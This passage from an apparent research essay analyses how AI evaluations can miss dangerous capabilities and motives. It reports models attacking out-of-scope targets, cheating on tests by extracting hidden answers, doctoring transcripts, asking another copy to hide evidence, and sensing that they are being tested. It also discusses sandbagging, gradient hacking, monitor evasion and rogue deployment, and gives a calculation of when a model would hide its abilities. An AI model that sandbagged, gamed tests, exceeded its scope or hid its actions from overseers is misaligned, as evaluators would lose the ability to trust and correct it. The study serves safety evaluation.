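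The researchers do not claim that ordinary training produces these models, and nobody knows whether it does. Their language models also lack the exact disguise that the theorem describes, so enough black-box tests could in principle expose them.

Even so, the theorem shows that a test result ruling out a motive holds only until the next update, when the developer has to test again. A result ruling out a capability should still hold after a small update within the stated budget. Developers can retest after each of their own updates, but they cannot retest every version that customers make by fine-tuning published weights.

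### One attack is enough

Finding bad behaviour is far more conclusive than failing to find it. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model carried out complete, unrequested attacks on targets outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI tested Astra before its public release and without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity.

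A single run like this refutes the claim that Astra would never attack an out-of-scope target in such an exercise. GPT-5.5's clean record is much harder to interpret, because these percentages could come from as few as 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. No attacks in 48 runs would only put GPT-5.5's rate below about 6%, roughly the rate measured for Sol.

The same is true of abilities. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* covers a simulated company network that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break into. The newer Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI stressed that such results show the minimum a model can do, not the maximum.

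Before AISI published its findings, Astra had a clean record on a similar test. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI responded by building a test from extremely hard hacking puzzles, with a tempting but unauthorised target planted beside each one. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this result did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world.

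AISI's test also drew on recent incidents and used difficult hacking tasks, but internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra did worse than Sol in this test, the reverse of their ranking in OpenAI's. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's test would have wrongly expected Astra to do better in this closely related situation.

Small changes to the instructions in AISI's test also affected how often Astra went out of scope. In the results that OpenAI published with the model, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. This is lower than the later 29.2%, probably because the two figures use different runs or counting methods. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went out of scope in only two of 500 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who stopped after 100 runs would have had a two-in-three chance of seeing no out-of-scope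 behavior.

Evaluation awareness can also weaken positive findings. Astra often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only what it rightly believes to be fake, the result is much less worrying. AISI was still studying this when OpenAI published the results. AISI also noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

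AISI also found 19 cases in which an agent went beyond the limits of the test in an earlier hacking evaluation with live internet access. These cases occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and the other two occurred in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The motive behind the act

An out-of-scope attack shows what a model did but not why. The agents in the live tests may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do, or they may have understood and not cared. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told them how they could and could not use the internet, and AISI itself lists this as a possible cause. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found the behaviour entirely unsurprising, given that AISI had supplied internet access and switched off the filters.

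Astra's behaviour in the simulations is similarly ambiguous. It often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking suggests that Astra had some regard for permission, but with enough regard it would have waited for a person to answer.

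The Hugging Face incident left far more evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted for one another. About 1,200 agents took part in the exchange, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible puzzles and were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. METR judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how that program worked, not to steal the answers.

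The word "seemed" is appropriate. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Agents had also doctored some of the evidence, disguising some of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

The motive matters because it affects what the agents would do elsewhere. If they only wanted a passing score, giving them solvable puzzles should remove most of their reason to attack. If training had made them keep pursuing any goal that someone blocks, the same behaviour could appear in ordinary work. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigators of such incidents to ask whether the agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. Investigators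 cannot answer the first question by reading the transcripts of one incident.

### Claims narrow enough to support

A clean record can still be good evidence that a system lacks a motive, if the claim covers a narrow range of situations and the evaluators sample from that range. OpenAI's coding simulation nearly meets these conditions. Its monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A 3 means a reasonable user would strongly object to the action, such as deleting stored data without asking, and a 4 means the action is part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received no 4s in 54,218 tasks. If the monitor catches such plans, fewer than about one in 18,000 tasks of this kind would lead to one.

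OpenAI also found 34 flags at level 3 for Astra and 73 for Sol. If the two models behaved equally well, chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap. Comparing models helps because some flaws in the test affect both and partly cancel out. However, a monitor that reads the models' reasoning may miss more bad behavior in a model whose reasoning reveals less.

The claim covers only the kind of coding work that OpenAI's employees do, one turn at a time, with simulated tools. OpenAI regards the result as evidence about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. Because the tasks are a sample of real work of this kind, a company could reasonably rely on such a result when deciding whether to let a model fix routine bugs. The result would be much less useful for deciding whether to let the model run the company's security systems, because the sample contains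 few situations like that.

### Evidence from inside the model

A claim about how a model would behave in every situation might need evidence other than its behavior in tests. Hubinger hoped for tests of how well developers understand a model. With these, developers could examine the model's internals throughout training and make sure that it never became deceptive, without staging the situation in which it would act on the deception. By his own account, nobody knew how to measure reliably whether people understand a model well enough for this.

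The easiest evidence to collect is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, although this text is not a direct view of the model's workings. This reasoning is also becoming less informative. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. When told to underperform without being noticed, Astra could do so even under monitors designed to catch this. It can also do harder tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead.

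Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is more promising. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, researchers at a company that studies the workings of AI models compare the scores that a model gives each possible next piece of text before and after a stage of training. They then exaggerate the change:

amplified score = score after + *α* × (score after − score before)

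The scores are on a logarithmic scale, so adding to a score multiplies a probability. Suppose training raised the chance of a bad continuation from one in a million to one in 10,000. With *α* = 1, amplification raises it by roughly another factor of a hundred, to about one in 100. Testers may then see the bad continuation within a few dozen or a few hundred samples instead of tens of thousands.

Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. About one answer in 10,000 was harmful, and amplification raised that to one in 30. Across Goodfire's mixtures of good and bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common. In another test, a model was supposed to repeat a hateful phrase only when a trigger word appeared. Without the trigger, it used the phrase in one answer in 5,000, and amplification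 raised that to one in 50. The researchers could discover the planted behaviour without knowing the trigger, which the input searches had mostly failed to find.

The method may also give early warning of what further training will do. Goodfire studied a model with about a billion weights that refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, both before a round of RL and 5% of the way through it. By the end of the round, it complied once in 100 attempts. The amplified version of the 5% model already complied once in 25 attempts, even though the 5% model itself had a clean record.

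These results come mostly from very small models, and the method needs a copy of the model from before the training that caused the problem. It would not reveal a motive that both versions had to the same degree. The model with the trigger word also occasionally produced its phrase without the trigger, which gave the method something to amplify. A better-hidden behaviour might leave nothing to amplify. Because the method exaggerates behaviour, Goodfire offers it for detecting behaviour and not for measuring how common it is.

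## How each kind of negative relies on the other

A low score on a hard task is evidence that a model cannot do the task only if the model was trying, so anyone who draws that conclusion from the score is also assuming something about the model's motives. The asymmetry argument, however, compares the two negatives as if evaluators could establish each separately, and evaluators sometimes divide the work that way. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten working days to test whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at the company. METR noted that it did not try to assess the model's alignment in its summary.

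### An empty search when the model may be hiding

Prompting and RL both depend on that assumption. Take again the model that evaluators suspect, with a probability of 30%, of being able to write malware. Suppose that their search misses the ability 5% of the time if the model cooperates and 60% of the time if it hides. Let *h* be the chance that a model with the ability would hide it. The overall miss rate is then

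*m* = (1 − *h*) × 0.05 + *h* × 0.60

If *h* is 20%, *m* is 0.04 + 0.12, or 16%. Bayes' rule then gives a suspicion of about 6% after an empty search, three times the 2% that would remain if the evaluators were sure of the model's cooperation. The answer depends heavily on *h*:

| Chance that a capable model would hide | Overall miss rate | Suspicion after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 2% |
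| 5% | 8% | 3% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 4% |
| 20% | 16% | 6% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 12% |
| 100% | 60% | 20% |

With *h* at 20%, the original 30% suspicion consists of 24% for a capable model that would cooperate and 6% for one that would hide. The empty search cuts the 24% to 1.6%, but the 6% only to 4.8%. Evaluators have almost ruled out a capable model that would cooperate, but they have learned very little about one that would hide, which would worry them more.

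Improving the search on cooperative models doesn't help much either. Halving its miss rate from 5% to 2.5% lowers the final suspicion from 6.4% to 5.7%, while halving *h* lowers it to 4.3%. To get the suspicion below 3% with the original search, a developer would have to show that *h* is below about 4%, which is a claim about motives and needs separate evidence.

### Evidence that a model is not hiding

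METR collected some evidence of this kind for OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The capability finding therefore depended partly on a judgement about GPT-5's motives, which was based on what the model wrote and what OpenAI told METR.

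Outsiders often have little evidence beyond what the developer reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight.

In Redwood Research's essay on elicitation, Clymer suggests checking a model's scores for signs of sandbagging. A model that has begun to sandbag may fall below the trend of earlier models, or fail easy problems while solving harder ones. The gap is easier to notice if the model sandbags on only a few tasks, and ordinary training is more likely to remove the sandbagging if it affects many. But this check works only when evaluators know roughly what score to expect. Clymer says he has no idea how well a model should be able to manipulate its own internal activity to fool a detector,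 so a model could hide that ability without producing a suspicious score.

In 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's own biology tests, while one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is that Astra sensed it was being evaluated and was less inclined to do well. He may be right, but the results could also differ because the two groups asked different questions, even if Astra wasn't holding back.

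Clymer's other suggestion is to show that the model cannot work out how to sandbag. He compares the model to a prisoner whose warden says, "try to escape so I can see how clever you are". Most people would see at once why they shouldn't try very hard. When Clymer wrote the essay, he thought language models could barely reason like this and probably could not do so reliably. If a model can't, evaluators have good grounds for a low *h*. But their claim that the model cannot write malware then rests on a claim that it is not hiding the ability, which in turn rests on a claim that it cannot plan to hide it.

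### What the model believes about its evaluators

Carlsmith's suggestion that a model may be deterred from hiding by its uncertainty about what people can demonstrate makes *h* harder still to estimate. A simple calculation shows how fragile this deterrent could be. Let *G* be what the model gains, by its own lights, from hiding an ability successfully, and *L* what it loses if people retrain it. Let *d* be the probability it assigns to people being able to demonstrate the task. Hiding is worthwhile for the model if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*, which means that

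*d* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the model would lose four times as much from retraining as it would gain from hiding, it hides whenever *d* is below 20%. A model that estimates *d* at 25% would therefore show its full ability, while a later model that estimates it at 15% would hide, even though the evaluators use the same training methods. The later model's estimate could be lower because it learned from published safety reports which tasks experts have never managed to demonstrate.

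Evaluators who rely on this deterrent need to know what the model believes about them and how much it minds retraining. Carlsmith himself warns that a model's calculations could be too hard to predict for evaluators to be confident about when it would sandbag.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

A model can spoil a measurement of its abilities even if it has no motive to look weak. METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

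When METR (2026) gave these tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its interim submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with such attempts:

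| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

An attempt at cheating shows that Sol took a shortcut, but not whether it could have done the work properly. Counting the attempt as a failure treats a choice as an inability. Discarding it follows Harding and Sharadin's advice to ignore outputs produced when the model was not trying to do the task, but doing so left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting it as a success credits Sol with skills it may not have, although finding a hidden answer can take considerable skill of a different kind.

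METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable way to support a capability negative when a test fails, but it depends on the earlier models' scores being sound.

The problem is likely to grow as evaluators turn to harder tasks. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems,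 and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful.

Most likely, the models aren't yet good at this. But no program can check whether a new test is useful, so evaluators can't easily use RL to find out what more the models could do. Redwood Research also expects a misaligned model to have a reason to underperform in AI safety research, among other areas. Inferring a lack of ability from a poor result on such a task therefore relies more on assumptions about motives than it would for a coding puzzle.

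### Whether demonstrations break the link

Fine-tuning on demonstrations seems to make a claim about motives unnecessary, because with enough good examples it should elicit a capability even if the model would prefer to hide it. The main assumption is that the model cannot gradient hack, which is itself a claim that the model lacks a capability.

A further assumption, which Clymer takes from Fabien Roger, is that what the model learns from continuing an expert's text carries over to continuing its own. In supervised fine-tuning the model continues the expert's text, but in the test it continues its own. A model that can tell the difference might learn to continue an expert's work well but fail whenever it recognises the work as its own. It could do this without interfering with the gradient.

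Models may well be able to tell their own text from text someone else inserted, partly because developers probably train them to notice when a user attributes words to them that they didn't write. Evaluators can make this harder by inserting human passages into a model's own text at irregular points. They can also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them. The password-locked models mostly answered well on their own after fine-tuning, but they had no reason to keep hiding their ability.

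Evaluators who rely on demonstrations therefore need to show that the model lacks some unusual abilities, especially gradient hacking. Clymer points out that testing for gradient hacking creates "a recursive problem", because developers would first have to elicit the ability. If they use prompts or RL, they again have to assume that the model isn't hiding it. If they use supervised fine-tuning, they need demonstrations of gradient hacking, which nobody has, and they have to assume that the model cannot gradient hack, which is what they are trying to find out.

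Some of the evidence against gradient hacking avoids this regress because, unlike elicitation, it does not depend on the model's cooperation. This evidence comes from how gradient descent works, and from the failure of people with full control over a network's weights to build a convincing example. Clymer also suggests adding noise to the model or training only parts of it, which might disrupt gradient hacking even if nobody knows whether the model can do it.

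The regress also leads to a less plausible suspicion than the original one. Many strong models can write malware, while nobody has shown a model hacking its gradients. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model able to write malware would hack its gradients and always escape detection, and that fine-tuning otherwise misses the ability 5% of the time. The miss rate then rises to about 6%, and the probability that the model has the ability after a search finds nothing rises from 2.1% to 2.5%, still well below the 6.4% left by a search that relies on the model's cooperation.

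The advantage could disappear as models improve. If the chance of successful gradient hacking rose from 1% to 20%, a search that found nothing would leave a suspicion of about 9%. The indirect evidence would also be weaker by then, because what people cannot build is weak evidence of what a much more intelligent system could do.

Redwood Research warns that developers may also no longer be able to fine-tune future models on demonstrations if those models reason in "neuralese", meaning internal numbers that people can't read. Developers would then have to use RL, which would require them to make an assumption about the models' motives.

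### Trust that rests on inability

Claims that a model is safe to use also depend on claims about what it cannot do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. METR expected that limit to weaken substantially in the following months.

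In that report, the agents' inability supports a claim about safety but leaves their motives in doubt. Inability can also support a claim about motives. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR of incidents including attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught such conduct, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have caught worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

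That reasoning holds if Sol would be no better at concealing a serious motive than a minor one. If Sol could choose which faults to show, the ones OpenAI caught would be poor evidence about the rest. METR recognises this and says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that ordinary testing before release cannot settle the question, because evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. In its later proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks developers to help analyse whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

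METR's earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6 relied on inability in a similar way. METR said it was more confident in its low estimate of the risk because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents or "dramatic new capability demonstrations".

The ability to plan and sustain a deception is unusually hard to rule out. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that plays the attacker in a sabotage test. To succeed, it must follow one plan across many separate conversations without sharing information between them. A model that can think of such a plan can choose not to follow it, and the evaluators will then see no sign of the ability. People may be unable to demonstrate the plan because they don't know what the model would expect copies of itself to do.

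Evaluators could end up arguing in a circle. They would trust the model because they think it cannot sustain a deception, think so because it failed a test, and accept the failure as genuine because they trust the model.

### Better models weaken both negatives

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has a motive to hide its dangerous abilities. Their audit misses such a motive 10% of the time if the model is bad at concealment and 90% if it is good at it. They also test the model for malware, with the same starting probability and miss rates as before. For simplicity, assume that a model that is good at concealment in the audit is also good at it in the malware test, and that a model that is bad at concealment is as easy to test as a cooperative one.

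In every row of the table, both searches find nothing. Only the models' skill at concealment changes:

| Share of models with the motive that are good at concealment | Suspicion of the motive after the audit | Chance that a capable model would hide successfully enough to mislead the audit | Suspicion of malware ability after both searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 18% | 16% | 5.6% |
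| 90% | 26% | 26% | 7.6% |

The third column is the *h* that evaluators should use in the malware test. As models get better at concealment, a clean audit becomes weaker evidence about their motives, which in turn makes a failed malware test weaker evidence about their abilities. Evaluators should also start with a higher probability that a stronger model can write malware. If they start at 60% instead of 30%, the last row ends at 22%.

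OpenAI's tests suggest that real models are moving in this direction. According to the company's safety report, quoted by Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It also showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The newer model's similar results are therefore weaker evidence of good motives than the older model's.

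Under Hubinger's rule, developers rely on capability tests until a model could cause a catastrophe, and then turn to tests of what it would try to do. But a model that can carry out a catastrophic plan by itself is probably also better at planning a deception. Developers would therefore rely most on motive tests just as those tests became easier to fool.

Evaluators can limit the problem by measuring part of the ability to deceive alongside the motive. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They also examined whether the models could tell evaluations from real use.

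Evaluators know which of their transcripts come from tests, so they can fine-tune a copy of the model to tell test transcripts from the others. If the copy still fails on new examples, the original probably cannot recognise such tests, and its good behaviour in them is stronger evidence about its motives. Evaluators need not assume that the model wanted to cooperate, but they must still assume that it cannot gradient hack. If the copy succeeds, the original may have recognised the tests, but the fine-tuning could also have taught the copy to do it.
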